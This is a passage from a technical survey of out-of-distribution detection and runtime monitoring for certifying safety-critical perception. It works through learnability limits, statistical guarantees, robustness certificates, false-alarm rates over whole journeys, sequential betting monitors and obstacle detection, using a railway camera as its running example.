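- The family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the family is.
- For every input, at least one classifier in the family rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

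A finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning to succeed in ordinary classification, but not in OOD detection. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC. For fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, they show that OOD detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice, because a grey image with one million pixels and 256 brightness levels has about 10 to the power of 2.4 million possible versions. With a single known class, the family of classifiers must also contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs.

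*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the result for distributions that do not overlap. It shows that no method works in every case, even with no restriction on the family of classifiers and when the required number of training images can depend on the unknown distribution. The proof uses a family of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. This family has a VC dimension of only 1, but a method would have to find the excluded number from examples that never contain it. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no method can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all cases. With 10% OOD inputs, this limit is 9%, while a check that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

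These theorems cover the worst case, so a particular check may still work well on a particular line. But they rule out the argument that a check must catch unfamiliar obstacles because its developers used enough ordinary images. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows how large the gap between the two kinds of guarantee can become. It tested a detector with a certified false alarm rate while an attacker moved the features of each OOD input towards its nearest in-distribution neighbour.

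| Share of the distance moved | Average false alarm rate | OOD inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificate remained valid throughout, although the detector ended up missing nearly all out-of-distribution inputs. Some unfamiliar objects look like familiar scenes even when nobody has deliberately made them resemble the training data.

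### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues show that detection can succeed if there are finitely many possible in-distribution sources. This requires that, for each source, a single classifier be nearly the best both at classifying familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of OOD input that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one OOD method to work everywhere.

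Garov and Chaudhuri examine assumptions about where in-distribution and out-of-distribution data lie. They distinguish uniform learnability, where developers can calculate in advance how many training images are enough, from non-uniform learnability, where that number depends on the unknown distribution. In the non-uniform case, the method still eventually stops with a valid result, but developers can't know beforehand how much data it will need.

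| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width between in-distribution and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a density that varies smoothly within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region also has a known maximum size |
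| No overlap, and the in-distribution region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex in-distribution region, and an in-distribution density | Yes | No |

The check accepts a new input if it lies within $\tau$ of at least one training input, and rejects it otherwise. This rule uses the nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ and threshold $\tau$. If a gap of width $\tau$ exists, the check never accepts an OOD input.

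The check also raises false alarms, because it rejects every familiar input that is farther than $\tau$ from the training examples. In a space with $d$ features, halving $\tau$ can multiply the number of examples needed to cover a region by $2^d$, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 features.

A certifier would also have to accept that the gap exists, which is an assumption about objects that nobody has seen. A gap is implausible in raw pixels, since a distant person on the track changes only a few of them, and feature collapse can remove the gap in feature space. Convexity is no easier to defend for images. A convex region contains the midpoint between any two of its members, but averaging two photographs of a track gives a double exposure that no camera on the train would normally record.

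### Guarantees from unlabelled data with a known share of novel inputs

Developers can collect data that contain some unfamiliar inputs instead of assuming a gap. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses one set of only familiar inputs and an unlabelled set that mixes familiar and unfamiliar ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means the guarantee holds with high probability and within a stated margin. The paper's example is a survey of freshwater insects in which some specimens belong to species missing from the training data, and biologists can estimate how many.

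Let $c$ be the share of clean inputs above a threshold, $b$ the share of mixed inputs above it, and $\alpha$ the share of novel inputs in the mixed set. The detection rate $a$ for novel inputs then follows from

$$b = (1-\alpha)\,c + \alpha\, a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{b-(1-\alpha)\,c}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 5% of the mixed inputs are novel, and the check rejects 1% of the clean set and 5% of the mixed set. From these rates, developers can estimate that the check detects 81% of the novel inputs, even though nobody has labelled them. They can then adjust the threshold until this estimate reaches their target.

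Division by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors. If the check happened to reject 5.5% of the mixed set instead of 5%, the estimated detection rate would rise from 81% to 91%. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that each set needs a number of examples that grows roughly with $1/\alpha^2$. For a detection rate of 90% at 95% confidence, with the error margin set at five percentage points, their formula gives:

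| Share of novel inputs | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 315,000 |
| 1% | about 35 million |
| 0.1% | about 3.5 billion |

The formula is conservative, and in the paper's experiments much smaller samples than it requires often came close to the target detection rate. In simulations with 10,000 examples per set and a 98% target, the method detected 97.5% of novel inputs when they made up 10% of the mixed set, and 93.2% when they made up 1%.

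An upper limit on $\alpha$ is enough for the guarantee, as long as novel inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. But a limit that is too high lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated $\alpha$ by at most one percentage point, the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 percentage points. Understating $\alpha$ is more dangerous because it leads developers to overestimate the detection rate.

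The theorem also assumes that later novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. This is reasonable for insects from the same rivers. On a railway, the recordings might contain plastic sheets and deer, but the detection rate for those would not apply to a fallen overhead wire. Unfamiliar obstacles are also so rare in ordinary recordings that $\alpha$ would be tiny and hard to estimate.

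### Guarantees from unlabelled images of the new conditions

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, need no estimate of the share of novel inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled training examples from one distribution, $P$, and unlabelled examples from another, $Q$, which can be completely different. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
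2. Search the same family for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled ones.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the inputs that remain, and stop when no such classifier exists.

The argument for the method assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family. If $h$ were wrong on many of the accepted unlabelled examples, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on them while agreeing on the training examples. The search would then have found a suitable classifier, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

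With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples and a family of VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, accepted errors make up at most $2\varepsilon$ of all inputs from $Q$, and the system rejects at most $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from $P$, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

No check fixed in advance can offer this guarantee for every $Q$. If the check accepts a wrong prediction on even one image, $Q$ might consist of that image alone, and every prediction would then be an accepted error. Rejectron avoids this problem because the repeated image would stand out in the unlabelled data.

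The assumption that the labelling rule stays the same is fairly reasonable for the train, since a bicycle on the rails counts as an obstacle whether or not the training data contain one. It is much harder to show that the network's family of classifiers contains the exact rule. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of $\eta$, the combined rate of errors and rejections can be of the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is 10% when $\eta$ is 1%.

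The guarantee also requires many examples. For an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, a simple family with a VC dimension of 10 needs about 14 million examples of each kind. A family with a VC dimension of one million, which is not large for neural networks, needs more than two trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable in general, so a better algorithm could not eliminate the need for most of these examples.

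Rejectron also gives no fixed limit on how many inputs from $Q$ it rejects. If the new conditions have nothing in common with the training data, it may reject them all. The error bound counts all images equally, so if obstacles appear in one image in a million, the system could miss every one of them and still meet a 2% limit. A railway would have to record each new line or season before applying the method to it, and the guarantee would cover only conditions like those in the recordings.

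### Guarantees from human labels during operation

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a check whose threshold people can correct while the system runs. At first, the check rejects everything, and an expert labels each image as in-distribution or OOD. Later, the expert labels all rejected images and a small random share $p$ of the accepted ones. The random sample is needed to find missed detections.

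For each threshold, the system estimates the share of OOD images the check would accept. It gives each OOD image found in the random sample a weight of $1/p$, to account for similar images the expert did not see. It then adds a safety margin that holds for all thresholds and times simultaneously, and chooses the most permissive threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is below the limit. Once the system has collected a minimum number of labels, the missed detection rate stays below the limit with the chosen confidence.

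The guarantee holds only if the images are independent and the distributions do not change. Vishwakarma and colleagues also propose using only recent labels when conditions change. This shortens the period in which the rate exceeds the limit but does not eliminate it.

The waiting time grows with $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the share of OOD images and $\alpha$ is now the limit on missed detections. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the method's formula for the margin requires about 19,000 labelled OOD images before the check can accept anything. If one image in 10,000 is OOD, an expert would have to label about 190 million images first. The method therefore suits a hospital that receives many unusual scans better than a train that rarely encounters an unusual object.

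It also limits missed detections, whether or not the network's prediction was wrong. The same calculation would work if the expert marked missed obstacles instead. That would be closer to what a certifier needs, but the system would have to collect a similar number of missed obstacles.

### Guarantees around a single image

Other methods certify that small changes to a given OOD image cannot make the network confident. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) considers all versions of an image in which every pixel value changes by at most a fixed radius. Its method, GOOD, calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron computes $2u - v$, with $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The bounds at the last layer give an upper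 bound on the network's confidence for every version of the image.

For ordinary networks the intervals become far too wide, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to keep the upper bound low on a large collection of OOD images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network receives a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The certificate shows that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can raise the confidence in any class to 22.7%. A network trained with outlier exposure, a common method, also had low confidence on the original picture, but an attack within the same limit made it highly confident.

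The table gives AUROC values for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images when the images are unaltered, after the strongest attack the researchers found, and in the worst case the certificate allows.

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Training against attacks (ACET) | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
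| GOOD, applied to the easiest 80% of OOD training images | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, applied to all OOD training images | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD guarantees an AUROC above zero, but on this task the guaranteed value is close to or below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the stricter version performs much worse on unaltered images. The results are far better when the two sources are easy to tell apart. For a network trained on house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 images was 97.3%, even with a radius three times as large.

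Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use randomised smoothing, which works with any network. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs. Averaging prevents the confidence from changing abruptly. If the smoothed network has a top probability $p$ above one half and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then any change with a Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ leaves the top probability at or below

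$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.6$ and their noise level of 0.12, the radius is about 0.03 and the upper bound is 0.80. This radius allows a change of 0.03 in one colour value, or a change of about 0.0005, less than one brightness step, in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. When $p$ is above about 0.66, the bound for the full radius exceeds 1 and gives no information.

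Franco and colleagues' complete system, DISTRO, combines a noise-removing model, an OOD detector and a separate network with a certificate like that of GOOD. This network follows earlier work by Meinke and colleagues and also ensures that confidence falls far from the training data, which addresses the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO reached an AUROC of 98.7% on unaltered images and 83.2% under attack. Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed value of 89.0% for smoothing, but they assigned a confidence of zero to every image they could not certify. This counts uncertified OOD images as detected, so the 89.0% is not a strict guarantee.

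The certificates look weaker at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, DISTRO accepted about 5% of the unaltered OOD images, but its certificate could not rule out that DISTRO would accept all of them if each pixel changed by up to 0.01. Smoothing also required processing 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which is too slow for a camera on a moving train.

Work on robust scores has continued. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on the observation that small changes affect the scores of familiar images less than those of OOD images. Its method searches around each image for the version that looks least familiar and uses that version's score. This improves on an existing score but provides no certificate. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) applies extreme value theory,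 the statistics of rare large values. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) returns to smoothing.

A certificate of this kind covers only images close to one starting image. A second photograph of the same chimpanzee, taken from a step further away, differs by much more than 0.01 in many pixels, so the certificate does not cover it. Covering all possible images this way is infeasible. Each certified region spans 0.02 of the range of every pixel value, so filling the space of CIFAR-10-sized images would take about 50 to the power of 3,072 regions, a number with more than 5,000 digits.

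Calculating a new certificate for each image during operation would not help either. If the network is confident that the track is clear, the upper bound on its confidence is also high, whether or not an unfamiliar object lies on the rails. A railway could still use certificates on photographs it has already collected of unusual objects, to show that slight camera noise or tampering, within the certified radius, cannot make the check accept photographs it had rejected.

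## From single images to hours of operation

The bounds on false alarms discussed so far apply to single images, but railways state their requirements, including the tolerable hazard rate, per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 5% per image means 1,800 rejected images an hour. A limit of one false alarm in 100 hours allows only one in 3.6 million images.

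### Alarm-free hours

If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For a rate of one in 100 hours, this probability falls to 5% after about 300 hours. If the developers fix the threshold and then run the check for 300 representative hours without a false alarm, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 hours. A trial with one false alarm would have to last 474 hours to support the same claim, and a trial with two would have to last 630. The developers need to choose the length in advance, because extending the trial after each alarm would give them repeated chances to pass.

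The formula for independent images also gives 300 hours, since $3/q$ is 10.8 million images. But the hourly calculation assumes only that alarms are independent, not that images are. The 1,800 rejected images might come from five tunnels that each cause 36 seconds of continuous rejections, in which case the operator would experience five stops. Developers should count each continuous run of rejections as one alarm.

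They also have to decide which stops were unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad discuss this problem for cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). A safe outcome after braking does not show whether the braking was necessary, because the braking changed what happened next. A railway can avoid the problem by running the check silently on trains with drivers and recording its alarms without acting on them.

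### Dependence between frames

At 120 km/h, a train moves only 3.3 metres between two images, so both show nearly the same scene. If the check rejects one, it will probably reject the next. For a long series of $N$ values with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + 2\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \rho(\ell)\right)$$

where $\rho(\ell)$ is the correlation between values $\ell$ images apart. Dividing $N$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would estimate the average equally well. In the simplest model, each value depends on the past only through the value before it, and the effective sample size is $N(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours. In an example from *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025), 18,000 values with a correlation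 of 0.8 are worth 2,000 independent ones.

Suppose the train's check rejects 5% of in-distribution images overall, but 90% of those that follow a rejection. The correlation between neighbours is then about 0.89, and an hour's 36,000 images are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. For correlation that fades more slowly, over a typical span of $\tau$ images, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates the effective sample size as $N/(2\tau)$. If that span is ten seconds, or 100 images, an hour's images are equivalent to about 180 independent ones. A limit of one false alarm per 1,000 images requires the equivalent of 2,995 independent images, which would take about 17 hours to collect, instead of five minutes if every image were independent. These formulas describe averages, so they are only a rough guide for rare alarms.

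Some correlation lasts for the whole journey, because the weather, the season and the line affect every image. If any two images from the same journey have a correlation of 0.01, a journey of $m$ images is worth

$$\frac{m}{1 + 0.01\,(m-1)}$$

independent images, which stays below 100 however long the journey lasts. To learn more, the developers have to record more journeys.

Salako and Muhammad calculate how far assuming that decisions are independent can mislead an assessor. For a safety monitor that has made a long series of decisions without a failure, they find the lowest confidence an assessor could justify in a failure rate of at most 1%. This confidence rises with the length of the series if all decisions are independent, but first rises and then falls towards zero if each outcome can depend on the previous one. It falls because a very long series without failures can also come from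 an unreliable monitor that has so far met only benign conditions.

### Whole journeys as the unit

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) handles the dependence between moments by calibrating on whole runs of a robot. At each step, the monitor measures how much the robot's new plan differs from its previous one and adds the difference to a running total. The threshold is set so that only a share $\delta$ of successful calibration runs end with a higher total. Because the total never falls, a run that ends below the threshold was never above it. A new successful run of the same kind therefore has a probability of at most $\delta$ of causing a false alarm at some point during the run. The proof compares only whole runs, so it holds however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.

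On the train, developers could record the highest score of each journey and use these values as the calibration set. With 299 independent one-hour journeys and a threshold at the highest recorded value, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of journeys will have a false alarm. This is almost the same amount of data as the 300 alarm-free hours. The claim holds only if future journeys resemble the recorded ones in railway line, weather and length. Length matters because a longer journey has more chances to produce a high score.

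*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that varies during the run, following the scores successful runs usually have at each moment. If the runs are exchangeable, the threshold also bounds the probability of a false alarm per run. On a railway, this method would make most sense for trains that repeat the same journey.

### Several rejections in a row

Developers can also make the train brake only after several consecutive rejections. The table shows the expected number of false alarms per hour if the check rejects 5% of in-distribution images. Each unbroken series of rejections counts as at most one alarm. The last column assumes, as above, that 90% of rejections are followed by another.

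| Rejections required | Independent images | Dependent images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 180 |
| 2 | 86 | 162 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 106 |
| 94 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

If the images are independent, six rejections in a row are enough to meet the limit of one false alarm in 100 hours. This takes half a second, during which the train travels about 17 metres. If the images are dependent, the same limit requires 94 rejections, which takes 9.3 seconds and 310 metres.

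The rule also delays real detections. If the check has an independent 80% chance of rejecting each image of an unfamiliar obstacle, it rejects all of the first six images in only 26% of cases. On average, the alarm comes after 14 images. The rule does not protect against persistent errors. Dirt on the lens can cause a long series of false rejections, and an obstacle with the same features as an empty track may not cause a single rejection as the train approaches it.

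### Checks on windows of images

A check can also collect a window of recent images and compare their distribution with that of the training data. SafeML, a method from 2020, does this with empirical distribution functions. For each feature, this function gives the share of values that are at or below $x$:

$$\hat F_n(x) = \frac{\#\{i : x_i \le x\}}{n}$$

SafeML stores the empirical cumulative distribution function of the training data and computes a new one for each window of runtime inputs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system keeps using the network's predictions. If it is slightly above, the system can collect more data, and if it is far above, it can call an operator.

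The original method gave no rule for choosing the window size or the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) chose the window size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a chosen probability. They measured the difference between their training and test data in standard deviations, using data from a driving simulator with safe, moderate and dangerous driver profiles. The most samples needed for any profile was 91. After adding a margin of 30%, they used windows of 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames per second.

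The threshold started at the distance between misclassified test data and a sample of the training data, then rose in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. With three classifiers, misclassified data were three to four times as far from the training data as correctly classified data, measured by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For the moderate driver profile, most of the distance measures had thresholds that separated good windows from bad ones, but the separation was much worse for the dangerous profile.

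Their network classified German traffic signs with 99.73% accuracy, which left too few errors for a test, so they removed one class from training, and accuracy fell to 97.5%. With enough images per group, a threshold on distances between the network's features then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications.

Both tests were easier than real operation. In the simulator, every classification in a bad window was wrong and at least 80% of those in a good window were right, so the results leave out the windows in between. Most of the misclassified traffic signs belonged to the removed class. The usual power calculation also assumes independent samples, but the frames come from four seconds of continuous driving. If neighbouring frames had the correlation of 0.89 from the train example, 120 frames would be equivalent to only about seven independent ones.

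A window check is poorly suited to detecting a single new obstacle. On the train, 120 images cover 12 seconds, or 400 metres at full speed. If an obstacle appears in the last six images, it can change the empirical distribution function by at most 6/120, or 0.05, however unusual its features are. With 120 independent familiar images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from a very large training set exceeds about 0.12 in 5% of windows by chance. The obstacle would have to appear in at least 15 images to produce a distance this large by itself. The Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to extreme values, but it still averages them with the ordinary images in the window. Window checks are more useful for detecting lasting changes, such as a dirty lens or the first snow.

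### Bounding false alarms over a whole run

Repeating a valid test many times does not give a valid test for the whole journey. The train's check performs 300 tests an hour on consecutive 12-second windows, so a false alarm rate of 5% per window produces an average of 15 false alarms an hour. Anytime-valid monitoring instead bounds the probability of any false alarm during a run, however long the run lasts.

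The method works like a series of bets against the claim that everything is normal. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the check rejects image $t$ and 0 if it accepts it. The claim is that, given everything observed so far, the next rejection has a probability of at most $q$. The monitor starts with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after each image:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t (Z_t - q)\big)$$

The monitor must set the stake $\lambda_t$ before image $t$ arrives, and the stake must lie between 0 and $1/q$ so that wealth never becomes negative. While the claim holds, $Z_t - q$ has an expected value of at most zero, so wealth cannot grow on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

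Now suppose that the monitor raises an alarm and stops betting when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Its expected wealth is still at most 1 at every later time. But in every run with an alarm, the monitor holds at least $1/\alpha$. Therefore

$$1 \;\ge\; E[M_t] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\text{alarm by time } t)$$

and the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$ at any time $t$. This result is Ville's inequality. For a limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

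With $q$ at 5% and a constant stake of 2, each rejection multiplies wealth by 2.9 and each acceptance by 0.9. Three rejections at the start of a journey bring wealth to about 24 and trigger an alarm. But after 100 accepted images, wealth has fallen to about 0.00003, and it would take 13 rejections in a row to trigger an alarm. The stakes therefore have to adapt. The method in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* stops betting while recent observations support the claim. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) holds back part of the initial wealth and uses it to start new bets later. Both methods keep the guarantee because the stakes depend only on past observations.

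The derivation requires the claim to hold at every step, given the past, but it does not require independent images. Video from an ordinary journey can violate the claim. In the example with dependent images, the probability that one rejection follows another is 90%, far above 5%, so the first tunnel could trigger an alarm. Developers could instead place one bet per journey or monitor a quantity for which the claim is more plausible.

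In *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026) apply the method to programs that follow an object through a video at 10 to 30 frames per second. Their claim is that the expected tracking quality stays at or above a chosen level. To measure quality, the monitor needs either the object's true position in each frame or a substitute, such as the tracker's confidence. With the substitute, the guarantee covers false alarms about low confidence, not bad tracking. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues note that such measures can stay high after the tracker has drifted off its target.

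### Two monitors for certificates

The claim fits more naturally when the monitored property concerns an expected value at the next step, as with a supermartingale certificate. This is a function of a system's state whose expected value must fall, or at least not rise, at each step. Two papers from October 2026 use betting to test whether such a certificate still holds during operation.

Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot climbing a hill towards a target. On each step it moves forward by 0.01 or, with 25% probability, slips back by the same distance, so its expected distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step. The monitor's score is 0.75 after a slip and −0.25 after a forward step, which averages zero as long as the certificate holds. If a steeper slope makes slips more frequent, the average becomes positive and the monitor's wealth tends to grow.

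They also prove a bound on the delay. If the average score is at least $\varepsilon$ and no score exceeds 1, then with a suitable stake the monitor raises an alarm with probability $1-\gamma$ within

$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha\,\rho\,\gamma}$$

observations, where $\rho$ is its wealth when the violation begins. With $\rho = 1$ and both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ at 5%, this is about 4,800 observations for an average score of 0.1, or eight minutes at ten observations a second. For an average score of 0.01, it is more than 13 hours.

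In the paper's simulations, the monitor often missed weak violations. With a controller weakened by 5%, the certificate was wrong at every step, but three versions of the monitor each detected this in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% reduction, all three detected it in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests whether an alarm can prevent harm. A simulated robot arm performed three tasks with faults such as a rotated steering command or a constant push. Without intervention, the arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 runs. When the arm stopped at the monitor's alarm, it left the safe area in 19. Most of those 19 exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. This result used an alarm threshold that was lower at the start of each run, which raised the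 bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the safe area in 40 runs.

The bound covers one episode at a time. If a railway treats each journey as an episode and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it should expect up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 journeys. To keep the chance of any false alarm in all 1,000 journeys at 5%, it can allow each journey a 0.005% chance. This raises the alarm limit from 20 to 20,000, so the monitor detects real violations later.

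### A 5% target that became 26.5%

A monitor's false alarm rate for whole runs can far exceed its target when the new runs differ from the calibration runs. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They set each threshold on validation data so that about 5% of successful runs would cause an alarm, then measured the rate on other runs. One monitor, a small network that predicts failure from the internal values of the robot's network, raised an alarm in 26.5% of successful runs, averaged over three repetitions.

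The most likely explanation is that this monitor's test runs came from different basic tasks than the data used to develop it. Even successful runs of a new task may produce unfamiliar internal values, which the monitor scores highly. Validation and test runs were therefore not exchangeable, and a larger validation set from the old tasks would not have solved the problem. A simpler monitor, which counts how long the arm has barely moved, had false alarm rates of 7.25% and 7.04% with two robot controllers. Its test runs were new, but they could come from the same tasks as its validation runs. The two monitors differ in design, however, so this comparison does not prove that the change of tasks caused the increase. The 26.5% is also uncertain because each repetition held out only three of the ten basic tasks.

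Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in distance scores. On one robot controller, a monitor using the Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 67.0% on familiar tasks and 51.3% on new ones. Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of failed runs and the percentage of successful runs that the monitor classifies correctly, so chance is 50%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms would be acceptable if every alarm stopped the robot and restarted its task. With one controller, about 14% of runs failed. Stopping a failing run immediately saved the equivalent of 0.23 restarts, while stopping a successful run wasted the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.3. Even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would therefore have wasted more time than it saved if it stopped more than about 3% of successful runs. For the simpler monitor, which detected 88%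 of failures but often late, the limit was 1.01%, far below its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. The same calculation for a railway would have to include the harm from a collision, which is vastly greater than that from a wasted attempt, but dangerous failures are also far rarer on a railway than failures were in these runs.

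## Runtime checks tried on railway images

The network in the train example gives one answer for the whole image, so a check always has a probability to use. But most railway research uses object detectors, as Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) note in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*. A detector draws boxes around possible objects, gives each box a class and a confidence, and discards boxes with confidence below a set limit. If it overlooks a fallen tree, the tree has no box, so the check has no confidence to compare with a threshold.

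Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that a detector trained on road scenes produced no box at all in 59% of the images from one set of unfamiliar objects in a common benchmark. The usual tests score only the boxes, so the published AUROC values for that set came from about 40% of its images. Montoya and colleagues also found that detectors locate unfamiliar objects more easily when the objects resemble a known class, though they often mislabel them. A wrong label matters little on a railway, because a deer labelled "horse" is still an obstacle. Objects least like the training data are more dangerous, because the detector tends to miss them completely.

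*RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a railway example in which the detector outputs "No objects" while a bicycle lies on the rail. To catch such an error, a check has to evaluate the whole image, or at least the whole track area.

### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a check to predict whether a detector has missed a person. They ran the detector, YOLOv8, on labelled photographs and marked an image as unsafe if at least one person had no sufficiently overlapping box. The check converts the detector's internal values into a list of 64 numbers and does the same for DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. Its score is the angle between the two lists. Training makes this angle small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone. Two random lists of 64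 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so an image that yields meaningless values from both networks should also get a high score.

The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Zimmermann and colleagues used 90% of 64,115 images for training and the rest to set the threshold, which they chose so that the check rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. They tested the check on 2,693 other images showing 10,777 people, and on six sets of unusual-looking images, such as sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. The table gives the share of people that the detector found in the accepted images.

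| Check | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Average of the six unusual sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| GRAM | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| Classifier using DINO alone | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| New check | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the two OOD scores hardly helped, because most of the missed people were in familiar images. The new check reduced the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, which matters more for a train, it reduced the share only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new visual conditions as well, but its results give 34.2%.

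The threshold has no statistical guarantee, and Zimmermann and colleagues set it on images that YOLOv8 had seen in training, so the false alarm rate on new images may not be 5%. Their labelling could also make the check look better than it is. The test images show four people on average, and one missed person is enough for an image to be labelled unsafe. The check may therefore gain much of its advantage by rejecting crowded scenes, whereas the critical image on a railway may show a single distant person.

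### Treating everything except track as an obstacle

Brucker and colleagues avoid the need to name possible obstacles by training a network to recognise track. Their method has three steps:

1. The network classifies each pixel as railway or background, using only a patch of 21 by 21 pixels around it.
2. A map and the train's position show which pixels ought to be track.
3. The program averages the results over neighbouring pixels, and marks an obstacle wherever enough of the expected track looks like background.

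Training used 26,810 image sections of clear track from RailSem19, a public railway dataset, and about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures as examples of things that are not track. It needed no pictures of obstacles on rails.

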